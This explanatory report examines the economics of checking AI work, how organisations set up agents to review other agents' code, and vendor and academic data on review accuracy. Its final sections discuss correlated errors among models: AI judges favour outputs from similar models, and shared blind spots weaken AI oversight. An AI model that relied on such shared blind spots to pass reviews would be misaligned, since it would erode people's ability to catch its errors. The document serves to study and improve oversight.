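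### A worker who chooses how hard to check

A budget for checking doesn't guarantee that anyone checks. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass on an AI's result unchecked, or check the AI's result first and redo the task herself if she finds an error. She chooses the option that is best for her, and her employer bears the consequences.

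In Huang and colleagues' default example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The employer also bears 30% of the worker's costs, for instance through pay. The AI costs nothing to run. Doing the task by hand costs the worker between 0 and 5, depending on how efficient she is, and the calculations here use 2.5. The units are arbitrary, and Huang and colleagues chose the values to illustrate the mechanism.

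Checking effort, s, runs from 0 to 1 and costs the worker s. She catches a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, where α (alpha) is her skill at checking. She catches more errors as she puts in more effort, but each extra bit of effort adds fewer than the last.

To decide whether to check, the worker has to know what catching an error is worth to her. Turning a failure into a success is worth 14, because she gains 8 and avoids losing 6. Redoing the task works 75% of the time and costs 2.5, so catching an error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5, or 8. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so checking that caught every error would be worth 0.35 × 8, or 2.8 per task, before subtracting the cost of checking.

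The first small amount of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α, so it brings in 2.8 × 2α, or 5.6α, per unit. Each unit of effort costs 1, so checking is worth starting only if 5.6α is more than 1, which requires α to be above about 0.18. A worker with less skill than this who uses the AI doesn't check its work at all.

At α = 1, the worker adds effort until the benefit of a little more, 5.6/(1 + 2s)², falls to its cost of 1. That happens at s ≈ 0.68, where she catches about 58% of the AI's errors. The chance of success is the AI's own 0.65 plus 0.35 × 0.577 × 0.75 for the errors she catches and fixes, or 0.8016 in total. Her total cost is 1.19, made up of 0.68 for checking and 0.35 × 0.577 × 2.5, or 0.51, for redoing work.

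| | By hand | AI, unchecked | AI, checked at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Worker's payoff | 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 | 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 | 8 × 0.8016 − 6 × 0.1984 − 1.19 = 4.03 |
| Employer's payoff | 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 | 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9 | 14 × 0.8016 − 12 × 0.1984 − 0.3 × 1.19 = 8.48 |

When the unskilled checker hands over the task, she gains 1.1 and her employer loses 1.85. She saves 2.5 in effort and loses only 1.4 from the extra failures, so her choice doesn't require her to be lazy or mistaken about the AI. With the skilled checker, the worker gains about 2.0 and the employer gains about 1.7.

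In a range between these two cases, the worker checks but the employer still loses. The same equations give these results for four skill levels, with changes measured against working by hand.

| Checking skill (α) | Effort | AI errors caught | Chance of success | Worker's change | Employer's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | +1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 69% | +1.17 | −0.94 |
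| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | +1.55 | +0.59 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | +2.03 | +1.73 |

The employer breaks even at a skill of about 0.37. Below that, the work would get worse, even though a manager would see staff using AI, sometimes checking it, and being happier with their jobs.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of checking, because Huang and colleagues leave out false alarms. A worker who wrongly rejects sound work would spend time redoing it. They also assume that the worker is as likely to succeed on the tasks the AI got wrong as on any others, though those tasks may be harder. If she could fix only half of the errors she caught, the same effort at α = 1 would give a success rate of about 75%, no better than working by hand.

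### Why behaviour jumps

In this example, the amount of checking rises gradually from zero as skill passes 0.18. If working by hand costs less than the 2.5 used so far, there is a sudden change in whether the worker uses the AI at all.

For any given level of checking effort, each task the worker hands over changes her payoff by the same amount. If handing over one task leaves her 0.05 better off than doing it herself, so does handing over each of the others. She therefore hands over everything or nothing, and a tiny change in her circumstances can switch her from one to the other.

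A poor checker, with α at 0.1, loses 1.4 through extra failures if she delegates without checking, whatever her efficiency. She therefore does every task herself if working by hand costs her 1.3, but delegates them all if it costs her 1.5 because she is a little slower or busier. The change hardly matters to her, but it lowers the chance of success from 75% to 65% and costs the employer about 2.2 per task.

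Training can also cause a jump. Suppose working by hand costs 1. The worker then does every task herself until her checking skill reaches about 0.35, when she starts giving every task to the AI and checking with an effort of about 0.75. The success rate falls from 75% to 74%, and the employer is about 0.2 worse off than before the training. This loss disappears once her skill reaches about 0.39, so it is a reason to finish the training rather than avoid it.

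Better AI can do more damage than half-finished training. Suppose working by hand costs the poor checker 1.2. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 70%, unchecked delegation costs her only 0.7 in extra failures, so she switches. The work's success rate then falls by five points, and the employer loses 0.94. An organisation that upgrades its agents may therefore need to review its checking, even if the old arrangements worked.

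The jump is sharp because the model assumes that cost changes in a straight line with the share of tasks delegated. Huang and colleagues also try a version in which the worker bears an extra cost of 0.1 × d², where d is that share. The poor checker then switches gradually, from no delegation when the cost of working by hand is 1.4 to full delegation when it is 1.6. A team of people with different skills would also change more gradually than any one member. Even so, a small change in cost can produce a large change in behaviour, so a team's record from last quarter may be a poor guide to the next.

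### Paying people to check

An employer could give the worker a larger stake in the result. In the example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to the employer. The AI saves her 2.5 per task but is 10 percentage points less reliable, so a worker who couldn't detect errors at all would prefer working by hand to unchecked delegation only if her stake rose above 25. That is nearly the employer's entire stake, so bonuses for good outcomes would be an expensive remedy.

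Paying for the checking itself addresses the problem more directly. Huang and colleagues consider a reward of 0.2 for each unit of effort, which lowers the net cost of checking from 1 to 0.8. In their worked example, the skill at which people start to check falls from about 0.18 to 0.14. They find that the reward narrows the range of workers whose use of AI harms the employer but doesn't eliminate it. The employer also has to be able to observe the effort, which a count of review comments doesn't measure.

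In Huang and colleagues' comparison, training people to check work is often better than training them to work faster. But the comparison assumes that a point of checking skill costs the same to teach as a point of efficiency, and anyone setting a real training budget would have to test that.

Huang and colleagues use real data only once, in what they say is an illustration. The data come from an experiment in which clinicians read chest X-rays with and without an AI's output. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases. With the AI, the same clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. This resembles the trade of quality for effort in their model, but the difference is two X-rays out of 38. Huang and colleagues then assume that their model is right and use it to infer the clinician's checking skill and stakes. With those values,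 the clinician should not have used the AI at all. The exercise shows how someone might fill in the model's parameters, but it doesn't test whether people behave as the model describes.

### Whether checking is cheaper than making

In both models, AI makes work very cheap to produce, while human checking costs as much as before. The models differ on how high that cost is. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of checking whole areas of work can exceed any reasonable budget. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, the most thorough check costs 1 and doing the task costs 2.5, but the unskilled worker still skips the check. So people can stop checking even when it costs less than doing the work.

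Some work is much easier to check than to do. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. A mathematical proof can take years to find and only minutes for a proof-checking program to confirm. A test suite does something similar for code. Catalini and colleagues accept these cases and add protein folding, although confirming a predicted protein shape directly still takes laboratory work. They point out that in such fields people can rely on an answer without understanding how the AI found it.

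Feng and Liu (2026) argue in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* that, for much scientific work, reviewing an agent's output takes as much effort as producing it. They list this as one of the limitations of "vibe researching", their term for research in which a person sets the direction and agents search the literature, run the experiments and draft the paper. They name code review and statistical checks as the tasks most affected.

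A statistical result illustrates their reasoning. Recomputing an average takes seconds, but to rely on it, the researcher also has to know whether the agent dropped the right data points, whether information from the test data leaked into the training data, and whether the comparison was fair. Someone who had done the analysis by hand would already know these things, but a checker has to work them out from the finished product. Feng and Liu hold that a researcher should be able to reproduce the reasoning behind every major claim. By that standard, much of the work that delegation saves at the start has to be done during checking.

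Feng and Liu present their article as a perspective and call for controlled experiments, so their claim that checking takes as much effort as making is an informed judgement, not a measurement. They also don't apply it to everything, and would accept a formatting change at a glance. In the closest evidence so far, He and colleagues found that AI-made changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. That suggests these changes are somewhat harder to check, but it falls far short of showing that checking takes as much effort as making.

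Some of the disagreement is about what "verification" means. Catalini and colleagues use the word only for judgements that nobody has yet turned into a measurement. Once a machine can run a check, such as a unit test, they count it as production. Verification in their sense is expensive partly because their definition excludes the cheap checks. A manager who uses the word in its ordinary sense, which includes tests, could see the average cost of checking fall without contradicting them.

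The same deliverable can also be quick to check in one respect and slow in another. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article from the business school where Catalini works, Murray lists writing code among the uses of AI whose results people can check quickly, but also describes companies releasing code that no individual could realistically audit. Both can be true because people can quickly establish whether code runs and passes its tests, while establishing whether it does what the requester meant and is safe to depend on can take as long as writing it. METR's maintainers would have refused about half of the changes that had passed their tests, which suggests that quick checks miss many problems.

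The worked example shows how much the answer matters. The table below varies only the price of the most thorough check, so doing the task by hand still costs 2.5.

| Cost of the most thorough check | Skill below which nobody checks | Chance of success at α = 1 | Employer's change at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, a tenth of the cost of doing the task | 0.04 | 83% | +2.45 |
| 1, Huang and colleagues' default | 0.18 | 80% | +1.73 |
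| 2.5, the same as doing the task | 0.45 | 74% | +0.14 |

If checking takes as much work as making, as Feng and Liu expect for difficult tasks, even the best checker in the example leaves the employer barely better off than hand work would. If it takes a tenth as much, almost everyone checks, but easier checking doesn't make up for a lack of skill. A worker at α = 0.1 would put in full effort and still catch only 17% of the errors, leaving her employer 0.83 worse off than with hand work.

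An organisation can find its own row in this table by having experienced reviewers properly check a sample of each kind of deliverable, recording the hours, and comparing them with how long the same work used to take by hand. The ratio will probably differ greatly between a bug fix with good tests and a market forecast, for example, so a single checking budget for both would be too high for one or too low for the other.

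## Setting up agents to review other agents' work

Review agents can take over part of the checking for roughly $1 to $25 per review, but a badly configured one mostly gives people more to read. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, began by giving a language model the changed lines of code and asking it to find bugs (*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*, 2026). The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised engineers to add error handling to functions that already had it.

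### Write the acceptance criteria first

Before the producing agent starts, whoever requests the work should write down what would make it acceptable. For the online shop's free-shipping fix, the criteria might be that an order over £50 after discounts ships free, that an order of exactly £50 doesn't, and that gift cards still work. The first criterion settles whether the £50 is measured before or after discounts, which a review agent could ask about but couldn't decide itself.

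The requester could instead wait for a first version and react to it. That suits exploratory work, where she doesn't yet know what she wants, but she may end up accepting whatever the agent happened to build.

Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* sets out a policy in which review agents compare each change with an implementation plan as well as a specification. The plan helps them catch work that achieves the right result in an unwanted way, such as by adding a second payment library. But they will also flag departures from the plan that the producing agent made for a good reason, so the plan should contain only the choices the requester cares about.

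Setting up agents to review other agents' work moves human effort from the end of the job to the start. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that had agents write about a million lines of code for a new product. The engineers' main job became designing the agents' environment, specifying what they wanted and building feedback loops.

### Run fixed checks before the review agent

There is little point in paying an agent to review a change that doesn't build. Running the tests and the review at the same time saves a few minutes if the change passes its tests, but wastes the review if it fails. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its review product, gives an average price of $15 to $25 per review. At $20 each, a team that reviews 100 changes, 30 of which fail their tests, spends $600 reviewing code that is about to change. At $1 each, it would waste only $30, which might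 be worth paying to get the reviews sooner.

For a report, fixed checks can recompute the totals and confirm that every cited document exists and contains the words quoted from it. The review agent can then concentrate on whether the argument holds.

### Choose what the review agent sees

Showing the review agent only the changed lines takes the least compute, but the agent can then miss a problem that depends on the rest of the code, such as another page that still uses the old shipping rule. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. For an analysis, the equivalent is access to the underlying data and the cited documents.

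The review agent should also get the specification, but not the producing agent's argument for why its work is correct. If that argument includes "the total excludes discounts, as the issue implies", the review agent may adopt this reading instead of testing it. Withholding the argument is a precaution whose benefits have not been measured. Its drawback is that a review agent given no explanation will report deliberate choices as mistakes.

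One way to limit that cost is to separate people's decisions from the producing agent's reasoning. Decisions, such as keeping an old field because a customer's software uses it, belong in the specification, where the review agent can read them. The reasoning can be held back until the review agent reports its first findings, and then used to help settle them. Human reviewers can still get a record of the agent's reasoning, as Osmani proposes.

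### Choose one reviewer or several specialists

A single general reviewer is cheaper, easier to maintain, and doesn't produce duplicate findings. Several specialists can each work from short instructions about one kind of problem, but they need a coordinator to combine their findings. Cloudflare and Anthropic both chose specialists. Neither has shown that specialists do better than one reviewer with the same budget, so a small team can reasonably start with a general reviewer and add a specialist when it keeps missing a particular kind of defect.

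In either arrangement, the reviewer's instructions should list what not to report. Cloudflare's security reviewer looks for problems such as passwords written into the code and ways to bypass a login. Its instructions exclude theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions, problems in code that the change doesn't affect, and suggestions to use a different library. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the instructions, because without them engineers get so many speculative warnings that they learn to ignore the reviewer.

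### Require evidence and rank the findings

Each finding should come with something a person can confirm quickly. For the shop, the best evidence would be a test showing that a £55 order with a £10 discount code wrongly ships free. Anyone can run the test in seconds, and the shop can keep it afterwards. But a test can be based on a misreading of the specification, and no test will show that code is hard to understand. Anthropic suggests a less demanding requirement, that the agent cite the file and line for any claim about what the code does, so that it can't infer behaviour from a function's name. Anthropic's product also checks each suspected bug against the code's behaviour before posting it.

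Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of showing someone a finding:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a finding takes £10 of someone's time to verify, and a false alarm does another £20 of damage, mostly by making people trust the reviewer less. A suspected payment bug that is 60% likely to be real and would save £100 is worth 60 − 10 − 8, or £42. A remark about naming that is 90% likely to be right but would save only £5 is worth 4.5 − 10 − 2, or −£7.50. The agent should not post the naming remark, even though it is more likely to be correct. Including evidence makes findings quicker to verify, so more of them are worth posting.

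OpenAI chose to catch somewhat fewer bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers would bypass a reviewer that raised too many. A team could reasonably accept more false alarms to catch more bugs in code that handles payments, where catching a real bug saves much more.

The coordinator, or the single reviewer in a final pass, then merges findings that describe the same problem and sorts the rest by severity. Each severity level needs a definition tied to an action. Anthropic uses "Important" for bugs to fix before merging, "Nit" for minor issues, and "Pre-existing" for bugs that were there before the change. The last label is useful because an author shouldn't have to repair an old login bug to merge a shipping fix. Anthropic's documentation also suggests capping minor comments, for instance at five per review with a count of the rest.

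### Decide whether the agent may comment, block or approve

| Power | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | A wrong finding costs little more than the time to read it | People can ignore a correct one |
| Block | Nobody can overlook a serious finding | A false alarm holds up sound work, so people need an override |
| Approve | Low-risk work doesn't wait for a person | A missed defect can reach use without anyone having read the work |

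Anthropic's product only posts comments, but a customer can write a rule that blocks merges when the product reports an important bug. The policy in Anthropic's guide leaves final approval to a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code. GitHub now offers an option to count an agent's approval toward the required number of approvals.

An organisation can start by letting the reviewing agent only comment, and record which comments prove right. It can then let the agent block work over the kinds of problem it is rarely wrong about. The same record can't justify letting the agent approve work, because it doesn't include the defects the agent missed.

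### Turn repeated findings into fixed checks

When a review agent keeps reporting the same mistake, a test or linter rule can usually catch it at lower cost. Some mistakes are hard to express that way, and Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, recommends writing rules for the reviewer to cover them. His example is a message name in OpenAI's own software that looks safe to change because the code marks it as experimental. Another OpenAI product already listens for that name, so changing it would break that product even though the code would still compile.

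In OpenAI's own test on changes with known violations, its reviewer reported 98% of the violations it was supposed to find when it had such rules, compared with 58.3% without them. The test covered only problems that someone had already written a rule for. Broad rules also produced noise. Srikanth advises trying each new rule on a change that should trigger it, a similar change that is safe, and an unrelated one.

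### How Cloudflare's system works

Cloudflare has published the fullest account of a review system in daily use. When an engineer opens a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), the system first filters out files that aren't worth reading, such as generated ones, but it keeps generated database changes because a mistake in those can do serious damage. It then decides how many agents to use.

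| Tier | Changes that qualify | Agents | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | A coordinator and one general reviewer | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines | A coordinator and a few specialists | $0.67 |
| Full | Over 100 lines, over 20 files, or any security-sensitive file | A coordinator and up to seven specialists | $1.68 |

The specialists check code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, compliance with the company's engineering rules, and whether the written instructions for coding agents are up to date. They work at the same time and can search the rest of the code. Each one labels its findings as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A critical finding is a problem that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit.

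The coordinator runs on the most expensive models because it has to judge which findings are correct. It merges duplicates, drops speculative points, and reads the source code itself when it is unsure. It posts a single comment and a decision. The system approves a merge request that has only suggestions, or some warnings but no risk to live systems. It withdraws any approval it gave earlier if several warnings together suggest a risk, and it blocks the merge if there is a critical finding. A human reviewer can override the block by commenting "break glass".

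When the engineer pushes a new version, the coordinator sees its earlier comments and their status. It closes comments on problems the engineer has fixed and repeats those that remain. If she replied "won't fix", it treats the matter as settled. If she replied "I disagree", it reads her reasons and either withdraws the comment or argues back.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19. Each merge request went through 2.7 reviews on average, which together cost about $3.25. The month's reviews cost about $156,000 in total.

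Engineers used the override on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. Cloudflare is proud of this figure, but doesn't say how many merges the system blocked, so we can't tell how often engineers rejected its blocks. The 288 overrides would be very few out of 20,000 blocks, but nearly half of 600.

The reviews produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. In the breakdown by specialist, 55% of findings were suggestions and 5%, or 7,425, were critical. That is one critical finding for every six or seven merge requests, which seems high for problems that would each cause an outage or open a security hole. Some findings may be counted more than once because the system repeats unfixed findings in later reviews, and the agents may also overrate severity. Cloudflare claims "impressive accuracy" for its reviewer but does not publish the share of findings that were correct.

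The company doesn't present the system as a replacement for human review. For example, a review agent can detect that a change alters how other programs must call a service, but it can't confirm that all those programs have been updated.

### What vendors report about cost and accepted findings

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their review agents, and all of the figures they publish about them come from their own records.

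| Operator | Cost per review | Typical time | Reported response to findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (internal use) | $1.19 on average | 3 min 39 s (median) | None published |
| Anthropic | $15–25 on average | 20 minutes (average) | Engineers marked under 1% as incorrect |
| OpenAI | None published | None published | Authors changed the code after 52.7% of comments |

The prices aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still large enough to affect the decision. Cloudflare reports what it pays to run the system, and counts one model that it hosts itself as free. Anthropic charges customers for what it calls a deeper review. At $20, a review pays for itself if one in 50 prevents a $1,000 loss, not counting the time people spend reading the results. At $1.19, one in 840 is enough. A customer who uses Anthropic's product to review every new version of a change, and needs as many rounds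 as Cloudflare, would pay about $41 to $68 per change.

The figure of under 1% comes from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the product's March 2026 launch post. It measures complaints, so it may miss comments that engineers thought were wrong but ignored. The post also reports that the share of pull requests at Anthropic with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agent's own comments may account for most of that rise, so it doesn't show that people are reviewing more carefully.

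The company's agents found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50. One of the most serious findings was in a single changed line that would have stopped users from logging in to a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. A system that assigns agents by the size of the change, as Cloudflare's does, would give such a line its lightest review unless the file's name suggested a link to security.

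A revision to the code is better evidence of a useful comment than the absence of a complaint, because someone had to act on the comment. But Trębacz and colleagues note that code authors often made the revision with help from OpenAI's Codex. An agent that applies every suggestion would produce a high revision rate whether or not the suggestions were good. When Codex had written the whole change under review, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a revision, compared with 53% for human-written changes. The review agent runs on the same model as the producing agent, so the two may miss the same errors.

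### Which comments developers act on

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments that three review agents left in 341 public Python projects. It counted a comment as resolved when someone on the project marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub.

| Agent | Comments | Resolved | Share of resolved comments about functional defects |
|---|---|---|---|
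| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 89% |

Copilot has the highest resolution rate, but most of its resolved comments concern things like documentation, layout and alternative ways to write the same code, which are often easier to deal with than a suspected bug. Comments that gave no explanation led to action most often, at 84%, and most of those were about documentation, formatting or names. An organisation that chooses a review agent by its resolution rate could therefore end up with one that is good at finding minor problems.

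Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code they could apply with a click, compared with 64.6% of other comments. The difference held for both functional defects and maintenance issues. It isn't clear that adding code to a comment would make it more useful, since agents may offer code mainly when the fix is simple. Developers were slightly less likely to act on longer comments. Together, the characteristics the researchers measured predicted whether developers would act on a comment only a little better than chance.

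To find out why developers left comments unresolved, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the author of the change had replied. In 112 of them, the agent had objected to something the developers had done on purpose. In 67, the agent was wrong. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Only 11 replies dismissed a comment as worthless. Because so many of the objections were to deliberate choices, it makes sense to write such choices into the specification.

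Those replies may not be typical, because 93% of the unresolved comments got no reply. The study period is also uncertain, because the paper gives a cut-off of December 2023 for pull requests but elsewhere requires activity after December 2024.

Other studies have found much lower rates. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of agents' comments, depending on the tool. Because results vary so widely, a published rate is a poor forecast for any particular team. A team can get a more useful figure by counting how often a comment leads to a change in the relevant lines, separately for each severity level.

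### How much review in public projects agents do

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had a review only from agents, and 16% had some human participation. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Many of the human comments were instructions to an agent or commands to automated tools. The remaining human comments, including remarks such as "thanks", made up only 18% of all review comments.

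The 61% figure probably has more to do with the projects in which agents were working than with how maintainers treat their code. When Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same projects, 71% of the agents' had a recorded review, compared with 65% of the human ones, and people took part in about 30% of cases for both. They also couldn't identify silent approvals and counted them as no review, so the 61% doesn't show that people accept agents' work without checking it.

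Among reviewed changes in those projects, however, people alone had reviewed 25% of the human-written ones but only 8% of the agent-written ones. Agents were already reviewing much of the human-written work too.

Qodo, which sells a review agent, claims that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. Chowdhury and colleagues examined whether review by agents alone works as well as such vendor claims suggest. In their sample from the same public dataset that Duma and colleagues used, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only agents had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

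This doesn't refute Qodo's claim, which is about how often people comment. It also doesn't show that agent review makes a change less likely to be merged, because maintainers may not bother to comment on work they never intended to merge. Chowdhury and colleagues also searched the comments on the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that projects had closed without merging, using keywords for serious problems such as crashes and security holes. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained any of these keywords. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the lower merge rate to this noise, but they didn't do the same count for the merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. For 36 of the 98, the agent was GitHub's security scanner rather than a general reviewer.

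### Noise, loops and unread reviews

More comments don't necessarily mean better reviews. Vaughan (2026) summarises a study by Fatima and colleagues of 7,416 comments from review bots on agent-written changes. The comments were generally clear and polite, but only moderately relevant to the code, and changes with more comments took longer to resolve. The comments may not have caused the delay, since large, difficult changes would attract more comments and take longer anyway. But comments still take time to read, and a serious bug is easier to miss among 20 remarks about style.

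When one agent produces the work and another reviews it, the review can also go on indefinitely. The reviewer will nearly always find something to polish, so the cycle continues if the producing agent answers every comment with a new version and every new version triggers a review. Anthropic's documentation warns of a one-line fix reaching its seventh round on style alone, which would cost about $140 at $20 a round. It recommends that reviews after the first report only important findings. That doesn't help if the two agents disagree about what the specification means, so a person should decide after a set limit of perhaps three rounds.

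Some people stop reading the reviews because too many findings have been wrong. Others see that the agent found nothing and don't examine the work any further, which Trębacz and colleagues regard as a serious risk. The merge can also go ahead without a finished review, because when Anthropic's reviewer crashes or runs out of time, its check ends with the same neutral status as a completed review. The check's title shows the error, but someone has to read it. An organisation that relies on these reviews should set its merge rules to check for a completed review of the latest version and treat work without one as unreviewed.

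## How much an agent's approval is worth

An agent's approval is useful only to the extent that it lowers the chance that the work is defective. Calculating that reduction requires the reviewer's catch rate, its false alarm rate, and the defect rate of the producing agent's work before review.

Suppose a producing agent delivers 1,000 reports, 200 of them defective, to a review agent that catches 80% of defective reports and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The reviewer flags 160 defective reports and 80 sound ones, and passes the other 760. Of those 760, 40 are defective, or 5.3%. Before the review, a report had a 20% chance of being defective, so approval lowers that chance by about three-quarters.

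A second reviewer of the same quality helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's, but very little if the two tend to miss the same things.

| Reviews passed | Reports passed | Defective among them | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| One | 760 | 40 | 5.3% |
| Two, with independent errors | 656 | 8 | 1.2% |
| Two, where the second catches only 20% of what the first missed | 680 | 32 | 4.7% |

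In both versions the second reviewer also rejects 72 sound reports. With independent errors it finds 32 more defects. In the last row it finds only 8, so people must check nine false alarms for each extra defect. If the second reviewer caught less than 10% of the defects the first one missed, a slightly larger share of the accepted reports would be defective than after one review, because it would reject sound reports at a higher rate than defective ones.

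The rarity of defects matters as much as the quality of the reviewer. If only 2% of the reports are defective, the same reviewer flags 16 of the 20 defective ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only 16 of its 114 flags (14%) are correct. Only 4 of the 886 reports it approves are defective, but that is mostly because the producing agent made few defective reports in the first place. If people stop reading the flags because six in seven are wrong, the defects go through anyway.

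A stricter reviewer can make this worse. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tuned instructions for finding errors in proofs, and some of them led the model to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. If 2% of the work were defective, only about one in 20 flags from a reviewer with that false alarm rate would be correct, even if it caught every defect.

### Measured rates for current reviewers

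An 80% catch rate is generous for defects that have already passed a project's tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three current Claude models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to a stricter set of tests and a later recheck of the labels. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but could not see the stricter tests or the official fix.

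The last column below applies their rates to the example in which 20% of the work is defective.

| Reviewer and effort setting | Average cost | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Defective among approved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | $0.04 | 33% | 6% | 15.1% |
| Opus 5.5, high | $0.12 | 55% | 6% | 10.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | $0.05 | 51% | 9% | 11.8% |
| Haiku 5.5, high | under $0.01 | 49% | 11% | 12.6% |

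So the best of these approvals roughly halves the risk. The effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering, matters more than the choice of model. At low effort, Opus approved 18 changes without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of them were wrong. Anyone who relies on an agent's approval should know which effort setting the agent ran at.

The catch rates may be too low, because some of the "wrong" changes may be acceptable. A model that later judged the issues found that 32 of the 55 might not require what the failing test checked. Shen and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the "wrong" labels were mistaken, Opus at high effort would have caught about two-thirds of the true defects. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software runs agent reviews, but results this modest do little to promote it.

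Asking the same agent to review the same evidence again is unlikely to help much, because it will probably give the same verdict. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, none of the verdicts changed, although with so few repeats the true rate of change could be as high as 16%.

### Why agents miss the same things

Two agents can make correlated errors because they learned from much the same text, or because one company trained both in similar ways. They may also share context, for example if the reviewer has read the other agent's argument for its work.

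An ambiguous specification can mislead even very different models. If both agents assume that the online shop applies its £50 threshold before discounts, the reviewer will confirm the producer's reading. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this by giving reviewers code with no specification and with faults that took specialist knowledge to recognise. The reviewers caught a given fault in anywhere from 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the fault and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. All five reviews by Claude raised a point about sorting instead and declared the function correct. Results varied just as widely for a panel of four models from three families. The panel test included only five such bugs, but they illustrate why adding another model can't supply a fact missing from the specification.

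A second approval is worth less the more the two reviewers' misses are correlated. If both reviewers have the same catch rate, c, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (rho), the second catches a share c × (1 − ρ) of what the first missed. A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means they fall on the same items. With c at 80%, the pessimistic row in the opening table corresponds to a correlation of 0.75.

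### What experiments on shared errors found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

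Shared errors also distort the grades one model gives another. If the grader would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this favouritism extends to any model that makes similar mistakes. Counting agreements alone would mislead, because two very accurate models often agree by both being right. The paper's similarity measure therefore builds on the formula (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually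 agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. After adjusting for the accuracy of the model being judged, all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

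Newer models still have this problem. In September, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When errors have correlation ρ, n judges provide as much statistical information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these three, that is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

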